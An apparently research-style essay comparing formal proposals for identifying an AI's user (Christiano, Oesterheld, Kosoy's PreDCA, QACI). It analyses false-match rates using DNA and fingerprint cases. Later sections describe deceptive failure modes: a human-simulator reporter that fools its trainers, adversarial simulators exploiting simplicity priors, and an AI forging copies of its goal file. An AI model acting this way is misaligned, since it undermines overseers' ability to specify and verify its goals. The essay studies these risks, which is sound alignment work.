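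The same problem arises with neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. If a network gives the right outputs for a task, is large enough, and loses almost no information between layers, then it implements every algorithm for that task, provided there are no limits on the translation. Sutter and colleagues found the required translations very hard to learn in practice, even though they knew the translations existed.

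*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts these as implementations in a minimal sense, but argues that a useful explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. In its example, a child learns to judge whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether those two judgements agree. If the child has learned a general idea of sameness, the same procedure should work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A translation fitted only to shapes and faces may not cover arrows.

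## How do existing proposals pick out the user, and what threshold do they set?

Several alignment researchers have tried to define mathematically whose wishes an AI should follow, and four of their definitions are precise enough for us to estimate how often a wrong candidate would match by chance. The oldest is Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which models a person as the simplest program that fits a record of their behaviour. Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) assigns goals to every pattern of cells in a simulated world. Under the protocol in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an AI searches for a goal-directed program that is in close contact with the AI. QACI, by Leake and Persson of the research organisation Orthogonal, searches for a computer file that a person has read, rather than for the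 person.

| Proposal | Candidates | What counts as a match | What makes a wide search costly | If several match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | All programs | Reproducing a record of the person's choices | Shorter programs beat longer ones | The shortest wins |
| Oesterheld | Every pattern of cells | No cut-off, only degrees | Complex or easily met goals get less weight | All of them count |
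| Kosoy | Programs that the world runs | Pursuing a goal well enough, in a tight causal loop with the AI | Complex goals lower the score | The AI discards that hypothesis about the world |
| Leake and Persson | Places where the file could be stored | A decoding rule recovers the file | Long or slow rules get less weight | The AI combines them by weight |

None of the four gives a number for how strong a match has to be.

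### The shortest program that fits

Christiano's proposal starts with a record of everything a person sees and every choice they make over some period. He models the person as the simplest program that makes the same choices when it receives the same inputs. The AI's goal then depends on what the modelled person would decide in better conditions, with a computer to help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity, because the designers specify a way of arriving at a goal instead of the goal itself.

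Chance matches are easy to limit here. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, at most 2^L programs have L bits or fewer. Each program produces one list of choices from the recorded inputs, so it fits a record of n coin tosses with probability 2^-n. It follows that

expected number of fitting programs with at most L bits ≤ 2^(L − n)

If a program for the person takes a million bits and the record is 20 bits longer, the chance that some program of the same length fits the record by luck is less than one in a million. Real choices are easier to predict than coin tosses, so the record would need more than one choice per bit.

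With a shorter record, the definition gives a wrong answer instead of no answer. For a record of twenty choices, the simplest program will be a list of them, or something simpler such as "always say yes". A million-bit model of a person cannot be simpler than such a list until the record contains about a million choices. Someone who made one recorded choice a minute, 16 hours a day, would take almost three years to reach that number.

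The definition also ignores how much shorter the shortest program is than the next shortest. Under a simplicity prior, a seven-bit gap amounts to odds of 128 to 1, so a learner could require a gap of that size. But the program closest in length to the right one will usually be a slightly longer version of it, so the learner would have to measure the gap only against programs that behave differently on new inputs.

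More data will not remove every wrong program. An earlier post, *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), raises the concern that the shortest program might describe the whole universe. If the laws of physics are simple, a program could simulate everything and then locate the person in the simulation. Hutter's estimate of 111 bits for picking out one person suggests that the second part would be short. Such a program fits a record of any length because the simulation contains the person. But it is hard to see how anyone could ask it a new question, since the person's inputs come from the rest of the simulated universe.

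Christiano did not think the 2012 proposal was an adequate way to control an AI. As far as Christiano knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences. The proposal is still a thought experiment in 2026, because no general method can find the shortest program that fits a record.

### Goals for every pattern

Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose states change at each step according to a fixed rule. The grid has no labels showing which cells belong to an agent, so Oesterheld treats every finite set of cells, at every time step, as a candidate agent. A grid of 100 cells contains about 10^30 such sets at each step.

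To find out what an unfamiliar organism wants, we might put it in various surroundings and see what it tends to increase. Oesterheld points out that this can mislead us. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases almost everywhere, so an organism that increases it probably isn't trying to. Any structure also looks successful if we judge it by a complicated goal designed to fit it. Bayes' rule deals with both problems:

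P(goal | structure) = P(structure | goal) × P(goal) / P(structure)

The rule treats the goal as an explanation of why somebody chose this structure. Oesterheld accepts that nobody did, but imagining a chooser makes the probabilities easier to define. P(goal) is a simplicity prior, which gives complicated goals little weight. P(structure | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure. For any one goal, these probabilities add up to one over all the structures that could occupy the same cells, so if many structures serve the goal equally well, each gets a low probability.

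Oesterheld leaves the exact probabilities open, but we can fill them in for a simple case. Suppose a fraction p of all structures serve a goal equally well, and the chooser picks one of these at random. A chooser who wanted nothing in particular would pick from all the structures. If the goal takes k more bits to describe than indifference does, then

odds that the structure has the goal, against indifference = 2^-k × (1/p)

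With a p of one in a million and a k of 30, the odds are about 1 to 1,000. The odds on a match in the running example are the same, because a prior of 2^-30 is about one in a billion.

The learner weights each possible goal by its probability, adds up the results for every structure that ever exists, and prefers the history of the world with the highest total, so it never has to decide which structures are people. If nothing has a goal, all histories score the same.

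Without a threshold, though, the small weights add up. A billion random structures include about 1,000 that serve the goal by luck. Each has a weight of about 0.001, so together they count about as much as one real person who certainly has that goal. Making matches a hundred times rarer barely reduces the total, because each remaining match gets almost a hundred times the weight. The total starts to shrink substantially only when p falls below 2^-k. A grid with 10^30 structures would have a far larger total.

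The accidental goals would largely cancel out if every goal had the same prior as its opposite, because random structures would then support both about equally and have little effect on which history ranked highest. A simplicity prior doesn't guarantee this, because describing the opposite of a goal can take an extra bit, which halves its weight. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures being indifferent with high probability. That is reasonable for any one structure, but may not be enough when there are 10^30 of them.

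The total also counts overlapping structures separately. If a person's pattern would work equally well with any combination of 20 particular cells left out, the total counts that person about a million times, once for each combination. A person with more dispensable cells would therefore get more weight.

Oesterheld mentions other difficulties. The infinite sum may have no finite value, or its value may depend on the order of addition. A person's utility function scores outcomes by how much they want them, and doubling every score doubles their influence without changing their preferences.

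The paper appeared in *Synthese* in September 2015, and its abstract calls the definition "not immediately applicable". Oesterheld's follow-up, *Towards a formalization of Hedonic well-being in physicalist world models* (2018), extends the approach from preferences to happiness, which it equates with believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. Nobody appears to have applied either definition to a world model that an AI has learned.

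### Which programs are agents?

Kosoy's protocol was first called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then physicalist superimitation, and is now called computational superimitation. In every version, an AI considers many hypotheses about the world and tries to find its user in each.

The AI first works out which programs a hypothetical world runs. *PreDCA*, an overview by Tamsin Leake, illustrates the test with a program that checks whether a number is prime. Suppose the program returns "true" for some large number. If the world would look different had the program returned "false", then something in the world is running it.

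This test requires the AI to treat it as possible that a calculation has a different result. Kosoy handles this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of beliefs that are too uncertain for a single probability distribution. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains that the agent holds a set of distributions and judges each decision by its lowest expected value across the set.

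The test should remove the dust grains, because they would have drifted the same way if the person's program had given different answers. But it can also add candidates. If two programs always give opposite answers, changing one answer implies changing the other, so both will seem to be running even if only one is.

The next step is to decide which of the running programs are agents. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation. PreDCA compares a program's policy with policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution that the designers choose. For a given goal,

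g = log₂ (1 / fraction of random policies that do at least as well)

The program's agency is this number minus the length of the goal's description:

agency = g − K(goal)

K is the Kolmogorov complexity in bits. If only one random policy in 2^50 does as well as the program, and the goal takes 30 bits to describe, the agency is 20 bits. Leake's overview gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at the goal of being exactly that table. Specifying that goal requires a complete description of the table, and the length of that description cancels out the high value of g.

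The same two quantities determine which goal the program probably has:

probability of a goal ∝ 2^-K(goal) / fraction of random policies that do at least as well

This is nearly the same trade-off as in the odds for Oesterheld's structures, with random policies in place of random structures.

We can also work out how often a random policy would pass for an agent. To score at least t bits for a particular goal, it has to be among the best 2^-(K + t) of random policies at achieving that goal. Adding up these probabilities for all possible goals gives

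probability that a random policy scores at least t for any goal ≤ 2^-t

because the weights 2^-K add up to no more than one. The score therefore includes a correction for trying many goals, just like the division of α among programs of different lengths.

The proposal doesn't correct for trying many programs. If a hypothetical world runs a billion programs that behave like random policies, a threshold of 20 bits could let through almost 1,000 false agents. A threshold of 36.5 bits would reduce the expected number to about 0.01. But many wrong candidates, such as animals and companies, pursue goals rather than behave randomly, so they can pass any threshold that people pass.

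Kosoy's 2023 post proposes a newer measure, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM). It uses the length of the shortest program that achieves a goal at least as well as the agent does, rather than a count of random policies. The score is that length minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the agent's prior beliefs, so a 500-bit program and a 120-bit description give a score of 380. The final score is the highest that any choice of goal and beliefs gives. A goal that merely rewards an agent for doing what it already does scores about zero, since it takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself.

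The limit of 2^-t does not automatically apply to the newer measure. Kosoy shows that ADAM scores are at least as high as scores based on random policies, up to a constant, but whether they can be much higher is an open problem. Kosoy also conjectures that if a random process generates policies, their average ADAM score will be no higher than the complexity of the process, up to a constant. Even a proof of this would not limit high scores enough for a search through a billion candidates, because an average of 10 bits would still allow a quarter of them to score 40.

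A capable agent can also score too low. A reader of the post pointed out that a short program can perform well by trying every possible plan and picking the best. Its ADAM score would be low because a short program is enough to achieve its results. Kosoy replied that this is why the measure is only a toy model, and a realistic version would have to account for computing time.

### Choosing one user

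After finding the agents, the AI has to decide which of them is its user. PreDCA first looks for precursors, agents that could have acted in a way that prevented the AI from existing. The programmers and the company that employs them are both precursors. PreDCA then keeps only the precursors that are causally close to the AI when it starts up, such as the person at the keyboard, and excludes those whose g lies outside the range expected for humans.

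The 2023 version identifies the user mainly by causal contact. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with its user, who can see everything it displays while the AI watches through a camera. During this early period, the AI and the user affect each other with very little delay. No other agent should interact with the AI this quickly. The AI then serves the user's goals as they were before it had any influence, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

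A loop like this could make the search much smaller. If only 100 wrong programs in the room were close enough to qualify, the threshold that keeps the expected number of false agents at 0.01 would fall from 36.5 bits to 13.3. According to a footnote, the designers would have to set the threshold carefully and keep other agents out of the room, or risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'". In that horror film, a scientist merges with an insect that got into his machine.

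Kosoy's rule for ambiguous cases is "If there are multiple users or no user, discard this hypothesis". The AI then chooses the policy with the best expected results for the users in the remaining hypotheses. In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain with one another over the policy.

Suppose a hypothesis contains m false users on average, and that they appear independently. If the real user is in the hypothesis and passes the test, the hypothesis survives the rule only if it contains no false users, which has probability e^-m. If the real user is missing, the hypothesis survives only if it contains exactly one false user, which has probability m × e^-m.

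| Average number of false users (m) | Survives with the real user | Survives with only a false user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The second probability is m times the first, so survival is evidence for the real user only when m is below one. If m were 1,000, as in the running example, the AI would discard almost everything.

A rule that discards ambiguous hypotheses may discard the true one. Suppose the AI gives 99% of its prior to a correct description of the world, in which a second engineer has walked into the room and also counts as a user, and 1% to a mistaken description with only one user. Taken literally, the rule makes the AI discard the correct description and act entirely on the mistaken one. Kosoy presents the rule as the simplest version of the protocol and says it is probably not the best way to combine hypotheses.

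The rule is also meant for a single user. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader", but suggests that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. A learner looking for all humans would need a different rule, since it should expect billions of correct matches.

Even the right user's behaviour may fit more than one goal. Kosoy conjectured that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour would essentially determine its goal, but readers found counterexamples. For example, changing how much an agent values the results of an action it never takes can leave its best policy unchanged. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated but suggested that other versions might be true.

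The 2023 post calls the protocol "currently informal". The theory had implied that running more computations could never make the world worse, and an update reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution" to this oddity. Kosoy has since published recorded lectures from 2024 and a master's thesis on how well infra-Bayesian agents can learn. This work strengthens the theory's foundations, but nobody appears to have built the agent detector or proposed a numerical threshold for it.

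### Looking for a file instead of a person

In QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a person receives a computer file containing a question and later saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. QACI needs no definition of a human, because the person is whatever turns the question into the answer. But the AI must find the file by searching every universe that a computer could simulate.

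A decoding rule in QACI is a pair of programs. One separates the file's contents from the rest of a world's complete state, and the other puts the two back together. To match, the first program must recover exactly the right contents. The pair must also work for every possible replacement file of the same length, which is similar to Chalmers's requirement that a system be disposed to respond correctly to inputs that never came up.

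Leake and Persson make the file more than 2^31 bits long (about 268 megabytes). If the bits are random, the probability that a decoding rule fixed in advance will find them in unrelated data is less than 2^-(2^31), a decimal that begins with about 646 million zeros. A typical DNA locus provides about 3.8 bits of evidence, so the file provides about as much evidence as a DNA profile with 570 million loci.

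But this comparison depends on the decoding rule being fixed in advance. A rule can contain a pattern of bit flips that turns other data, such as a film on someone's hard drive, into the file, just as the tables make any dust grain fit any record. Such a rule passes the test even for replacement files, because the flips are reversible. If every decoding rule had the same weight, everything large enough to hold the file would match it.

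QACI avoids this by giving longer programs less weight, since a pattern of flips is as long as the file. One formula Leake and Persson suggest divides a program's weight by four for every bit of length, which keeps the total weight finite even if every string of bits counts as a program.

If the genuine decoding rule takes a million bits, it has about 4^(2.1 billion) times the weight of a rule with a pattern of flips. Chance matches among other short rules are just as unlikely. Even if we allow every rule of up to a billion bits and apply each in 10^100 places, we should expect only about 2^-(1.1 billion) false matches. Leake and Persson say that if 2^31 bits were too few, something would be fundamentally wrong with the scheme and no manageable length would fix it.

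Computing time is penalized much less than length. A decoding rule's weight is divided by the number of steps it takes, so running a trillion times longer reduces its weight no more than 20 extra bits of length would. There is no penalty for the size of the rest of the world that the rule separates from the file.

The file may also exist in several places, because computers make backups. For each decoding rule, QACI keeps only the matching states that are closest in time to the expected one. Leake and Persson intend this mainly to stop an adversary from making copies of the file to take over the search.

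### Signed answers

Answers are harder to recognise than questions, because nobody knows their contents in advance. QACI therefore requires each answer to begin with a 2^31-bit signature. A hash function calculates this signature from the question and the answer; it is a fixed program that turns any text into a string of a set length.

Anyone with the hash program can reproduce the signature, even though it looks random. A false decoding rule can therefore calculate the signature of an invented answer instead of storing all 2^31 bits, then use it to turn a blank stretch of memory into a signed answer. This adds only the length of the hash program and the invented text to the rule, so the signature gives much less protection than its length suggests. Leake and Persson recognise the problem and hope to find a definition of the hash function that prevents decoding rules from calculating it.

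A genuine answer can still outweigh a forged one because QACI lets its searches share information. A rule that already describes how to read a particular laptop needs only a date and a memory address to find the answer. If the date and address take 100 bits and the hash program takes 1,000, the genuine answer has at least 4^900 times the weight of a forged one.

The forgery becomes a problem if the imagined person never saves an answer. The weights in QACI normally add up to much less than one, and their total measures how well the search has found its target. But for each location of the question, Leake and Persson rescale the resulting action scores so that their weights add up to one, to keep a question from losing influence because its answer is hard to find. If only forged answers remain, they get all the weight. A learner makes the same mistake if it leaves out π_0, the probability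 that the humans are missing from its list.

QACI runs each answer as a mathematical formula for scoring the AI's actions, so ordinary text and random data don't count. Formulas that nobody wrote can still pass, and the shortest ones have the most weight. An AI that found only these would therefore follow a very simple one.

When several locations match, QACI combines their scores, and may do so with a weighted average. Each score lies between zero and one, so a false location with 0.1% of the total weight can change an action's average by at most 0.001. This could change which action is chosen only if the genuine locations score the best actions almost equally. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another.

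QACI's developers describe their formalisation as having most of the critical details filled in, though they mark the method of combining scores as provisional. Nobody appears to have built a working version. The huge margin against chance matches depends on the genuine decoding rule being much shorter than the file, and nobody has measured how long such a rule would be.

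## When does more evidence fail to remove the wrong candidates?

A wrong candidate that matches by chance has to match by chance again with every new observation, so the evidence needed grows slowly with the size of the search. But some wrong candidates match for reasons other than chance, and more of the same evidence may not remove them.

### Brothers, uncles and twins

By Weir's figures, each DNA locus provides an average of 3.5 bits of evidence against an unrelated person but only 1.4 against a full sibling. Identical twins have the same profile, apart from rare mutations, so testing even a thousand loci would provide no evidence against a twin.

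When an offender's DNA profile is not in a database, police sometimes search for a close relative instead, which is called familial searching. Slooten and Meester tested this by adding simulated siblings of 100 invented offenders to the 99,979 ten-locus profiles in the Dutch national database. The true sibling ranked first in 31% of searches and in the top 100 in 73%. In the other 27%, at least 100 unrelated people ranked above the true sibling. Those people resembled the offender by coincidence, so testing more loci would move them down the list.

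Slooten and Meester note that testing more independent loci would not distinguish a half-brother from an uncle or a grandfather. Each has a one in two chance of sharing an inherited copy of the DNA at any given locus, so all three relationships predict the same pattern of matches. A date of birth might distinguish them, because a man is always older than his grandson.

### A millionth of a bit per choice

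Evidence against a wrong candidate accumulates faster when its predictions differ more from those of the right candidate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference as the average number of bits of evidence that each observation provides in favour of the right candidate.

Suppose a learner has narrowed its search to the right person and one rival, which start out equally likely. It needs 6.6 bits to be 99% sure. If the right candidate predicts every choice, and the person makes one recorded choice a minute for 16 hours a day, the results are:

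| How often the rival agrees with the person | Bits per choice | Choices needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7 | 7 minutes |
| 93.3% | 0.1 | 66 | about an hour |
| 99.93% | 0.001 | 6,600 | a week |
| 99.99993% | 0.000001 | 6.6 million | 19 years |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough | never |

Forty choices would remove almost all the chance matches in the running example. But a rival candidate that differs by a millionth of a bit per choice would still have a 99.997% chance of matching after forty choices, and a 50% chance after a million choices.

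Some near-perfect but wrong candidates are harmless, such as humanity minus one skin cell. Others match the person's breakfast choices but differ on something that rarely comes up, such as whether to go to war. A single question about war could distinguish them from the person faster than years of observing breakfast choices.

If two candidates predict exactly the same data, the learner can't use that data to tell them apart. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for two possible worlds that would produce the same archive of observations but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive has the same probability of choosing a given action in both worlds. The probabilities of the two actions add up to at most one, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure is right no more than half the time. A longer archive doesn't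 help, but the paper adds that a reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a justified restriction on the possible worlds could settle which action is right.

### The closest print among 47 million people

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a plastic bag. The FBI searched for it in databases covering more than 47 million people. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), on 19 March the FBI identified the print as belonging to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents watched him around the clock and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left custody the next day, and the FBI apologised.

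The first examiner had listed 15 details that the print shared with Mayfield's finger. Ten of them also matched Daoud's, although published reports of similar prints from different people had never shown more than eight or nine matching details. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General points out that the search software had worked as intended. A search for the most similar prints will find the source if it is in the database, but also the people whose prints are most likely to mislead an examiner. With ten fingers each, 47 million people have 470 million prints, so even a one in 470 million resemblance should turn up about once.

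This resemblance was a coincidence, and a clearer print would probably have exposed it. But the examiners also saw details that weren't there. Five of the 15 matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were in blurred or ambiguous parts of the print, and the first examiner had not marked any of them before seeing Mayfield's prints. If each had counted for two bits, together they would have multiplied the odds by about 1,000 without adding any information. A learner that reinterprets unclear data to fit its leading candidate would make the same mistake. To avoid this, it should decide how to read the data before it looks at the candidates.

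An examiner who had spent 14 years on a certification board told the Inspector General's investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which began with a computer search. This is one person's recollection, and we can't tell from it how many correct identifications also began that way.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners difficult pairs of fingerprints, including non-matching pairs chosen from searches of prints from 58 million people. Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or about 0.15%. At that rate, an examiner who compared a print with 20 wrong candidates would have about a 3% chance of at least one false identification.

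No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second examination would have caught all six. In Mayfield's case, two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed with the first examiner, but all three knew what the FBI had already concluded, so their examinations were not independent.

### The same behaviour, the opposite wishes

Even a learner that finds the right person may not be able to work out what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

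Any reward function fits any behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. Learning theorists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations, but here some of the simplest explanations are useless:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner is just a list of what they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
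- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, so describing any pair that fits takes at least about as many bits as describing the behaviour. Each of these three pairs can be described by adding only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the shortest explanations in any reasonable programming language.

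Another explanation reverses every score in the correct reward function and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever the reward function favours. The two changes cancel out, so it predicts the same behaviour as the correct explanation. For example, it would explain parents looking after their children well by saying that they hate their children and are hopeless at harming them, rather than that they love them.

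The mirror image may be slightly longer than the correct explanation. If the two reversals took ten bits to describe, a simplicity prior would favour the correct explanation by about 1,000 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann proved only that the two have similar lengths, which allows for this difference. The three useless explanations are a bigger problem. If the correct explanation were 1,000 bits longer than they are, the prior would favour them by about 2^1,000 to 1, and no observation of behaviour could change that.

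Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is much longer. A realistic planner would have to specify the strength of every bias, for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are mistakes, and the same person may judge differently on another day. This suggests that a description of someone's behaviour does not contain enough information to identify their mistakes.

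People still manage to infer one another's wishes, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a learner would need them too, because it could not derive them from behaviour alone.

Some ambiguity remains even if the planner is known. Suppose we give a person extra points for being in the kitchen, but charge each action for the points it can be expected to lead to. With s for the current situation, a for the action and s′ for the next situation, the new reward is

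new reward = old reward + Φ(s) − β × expected value of Φ(s′)

Here Φ gives the extra points for each situation, and β is the factor by which the person discounts the future. The additions cancel over time, so the person's best plan stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that no method can use behaviour alone to distinguish such rewards, however rich the data.

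Watching the person in other environments can reduce this ambiguity, because the points no longer cancel when actions have different consequences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that data from several environments has this effect. The ambiguity matters for the same reason, since a powerful AI might change the consequences of many actions, so that the best actions under the wrong reward are no longer the best under the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain however many environments are observed, because the planner is also unknown.

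### The human simulator

A learner's answers can also look right throughout training and go wrong afterwards. In the vault example of Christiano and colleagues, engineers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it only on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer.

One reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the AI's world model and gives its location in human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give identical answers in training and differ only when a plan makes the video misleading, which is when the engineers need an honest answer.

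Perfect labels provide no evidence for choosing between the direct translator and the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Suppose people mislabel 1% of the examples, in ways that the simulator predicts perfectly. If the learner treats each label as 99% reliable, the evidence against the direct translator averages 0.08 bits per label. This adds up to 81 bits after 1,000 labels and 808 bits after 10,000. A simplicity prior that favoured the direct translator by 100 bits would outweigh the first total but not the second.

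Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better training data and find a possible failure in each. The human simulator is hard to remove because people supply the labels, and they can't label a situation correctly if they have been fooled about it.

### When the laboratory makes a mistake

In 1993 a Tulsa jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape after a laboratory reported a DNA match, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the attacker's DNA from the victim's, and the mixture happened to look like Durham's profile. Later tests ruled him out, and he left prison in 1997.

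A match probability of one in a billion does not allow for mistakes like this. Forensic statisticians can include them by adding e, the probability that a laboratory reports a match between two profiles that are actually different. If the laboratory never misses a true match, then

likelihood ratio of a reported match = 1 / (p + e(1 − p))

As p gets smaller, the ratio levels off near 1/e. If e is one in 1,000, a reported match on a one-in-a-billion profile has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, or ten bits of evidence instead of 30. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the suspect being the source, the match makes them about even.

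The same limit would apply to a value learner whose matching software sometimes made mistakes. A false-match rate, e, of one in 10,000 would produce about 100,000 false matches among the billion wrong candidates, even if p were zero. For 99% confidence, e would have to be as low as the 10^-11 already required of p.

Repeating the test lowers the limit if the errors are independent. Two independent tests, each with a 1% error rate, will both be wrong about one time in 10,000. But if someone contaminated the sample before the laboratory divided it, both tests will give the same wrong answer.

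The value of e also depends on the kind of error. A misread profile is unlikely to match any particular stranger, but a sample contaminated with a suspect's own DNA will match that suspect very well. Searching a database avoids some of this risk because laboratories usually process the crime sample and the database samples at different times, often in different places. The equivalent in a value learner would be a fault that copied the person's recorded choices into the data on a wrong candidate, so that the candidate matched perfectly however long the record was.

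Random mislabelling is less serious than a mix-up of whole records, because more answers can make up for it. If 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, independently of one another, each answer still provides about half a bit of evidence against a candidate that guesses at random, so the learner needs about twice as many answers as it would if they were all correct. But if there is a 1% chance that a mix-up of user accounts has given the learner somebody else's entire record, then without other evidence it can never be more than 99% sure that it has found the right person, even with a billion recorded choices.

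### Certain of the wrong answer

Errors in a learner's assumptions about people can also set a limit. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons that companies use to train language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. The usual method gives each answer a score and assumes that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores. Xing's model is

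log-odds of a choice = default tendency + attention × true difference in value

If people choose each answer half the time, the answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is hard to notice. The number of comparisons needed to tell which is better grows as 1/(attention² × difference²). At a tenth of the attention, the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons, and at zero attention no number is enough. If the learner also doesn't know people's attention or default tendencies, it cannot generally separate these from the true values using comparisons alone.

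Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People slightly prefer A to B and A to C, but they prefer B to C five times as strongly because the difference is easier to see. The majority is correct in every comparison, yet the usual method, given equal numbers of each comparison, ranks B above A because it gives B so much credit for beating C. Collecting more comparisons only makes the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

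In this case the learner could notice the problem. If each answer had a single score, the log-odds for A over B and B over C would add up to those for A over C, and here they don't. Xing found a similar inconsistency, larger than sampling noise, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. But the test misses some biases. If people consistently favour concise answers, the learner can add that bias to each answer's score, and the log-odds will still add up.

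*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that a model of human decisions that rests on a wrong assumption can fit someone's behaviour perfectly and still get their rewards wrong. The model's predictions may also fail when circumstances change. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even a very mild error in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In their longer paper, they argue that nobody will realistically be able to build a model of human behaviour with no errors.

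If the right rule is missing from a learner's list and the learner doesn't allow for that possibility, it will usually settle on the wrong rule that best fits the evidence. For example, if one wrong rule predicts choices better than another by an average of 0.01 bits per choice, 10,000 choices will favour the better one by about 100 bits.

### Matches that someone has arranged

A candidate can also match because another agent wants it to. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano considers the possibility that someone with much more computing power is simulating the person researchers want to define. The simulator could then control what the person experiences, and so the result of any experiment the researchers use to define them.

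This leads to a more general argument that agents could exploit a simplicity prior:

1. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent agents may develop in some of them.
2. These agents might work out that learners elsewhere rely on a simplicity prior.
3. They could simulate a learner's situation and write out a matching record somewhere easy to describe.
4. The program "run this universe and read the record at this place" would then fit the learner's evidence, and the agents would control what it predicted next.

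Because the agents copy the record on purpose, the weight of their match depends on the length of their program, not on the probability of a chance match. If the genuine decoding rule takes 1,000 bits, while the agents' universe takes 300 and the location of the record takes 100, the arranged match has 2^600 times the weight of the genuine rule. If the genuine rule takes only 300 bits, it has 2^100 times the weight of the arranged match. Nobody knows any of these lengths, so the danger is possible but its likelihood is unknown.

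One objection is that the agents can keep their influence only by predicting the person correctly, because a false prediction permanently lowers their candidate's weight. Kosoy replies that a single false prediction might be enough to make the AI do something catastrophic and irreversible. An AI that only makes predictions could ask its user whenever its leading hypotheses disagreed.

Kosoy considers value learning harder to protect, because hypotheses can make the same predictions about everything observable and still attribute different values to the user. A malicious hypothesis could use a "Truman show" interpretation, in which the user is an alien who knows the world is simulated and therefore pretends to have human values. Watching the user's behaviour cannot refute this interpretation, just as it cannot refute Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image.

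The agents could also live in our own universe. Leake distinguishes accidental mistakes in QACI's search for a file from adversarial ones, in which an agent creates false locations. An AI might fill almost all of the space it could ever reach with fake copies of the file that defines its goal. If a billion fakes were each as easy to locate as the original and the search counted them all, together they would have a billion times the original's weight. A longer file would not help, since the AI could copy that too.

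Leake suggests using the order of events instead. The search would find when the AI first appeared and consider only files from before then, because the AI could not have forged anything before it existed. This would not stop agents that were already active, and Leake also mentions distant aliens as possible attackers.

### Could a simulator pass as the user?

Kosoy's protocol identifies the user by how quickly the user and the AI affect each other. In an online exchange, a critic asked whether someone simulating the AI's world could pass this test. That person could slow the simulation, read the AI's output before the simulated user did, and respond through tiny changes to the simulated physics.

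Kosoy replied that the test has a threshold, so the simulator would not replace the user merely by being faster. If both the simulator and the user were within the threshold, the AI would find two users and discard the hypothesis.

The critic then suggested that the simulator might also slow the user down until only the simulator passed. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, or the AI's observations will refute it. That includes the AI and the user responding to each other, so the simulator can't slow that loop. The critic pointed out that a simulator could add delays in places the AI doesn't observe, such as inside the user's brain. Kosoy replied that a slight delay would still leave the user within the threshold.

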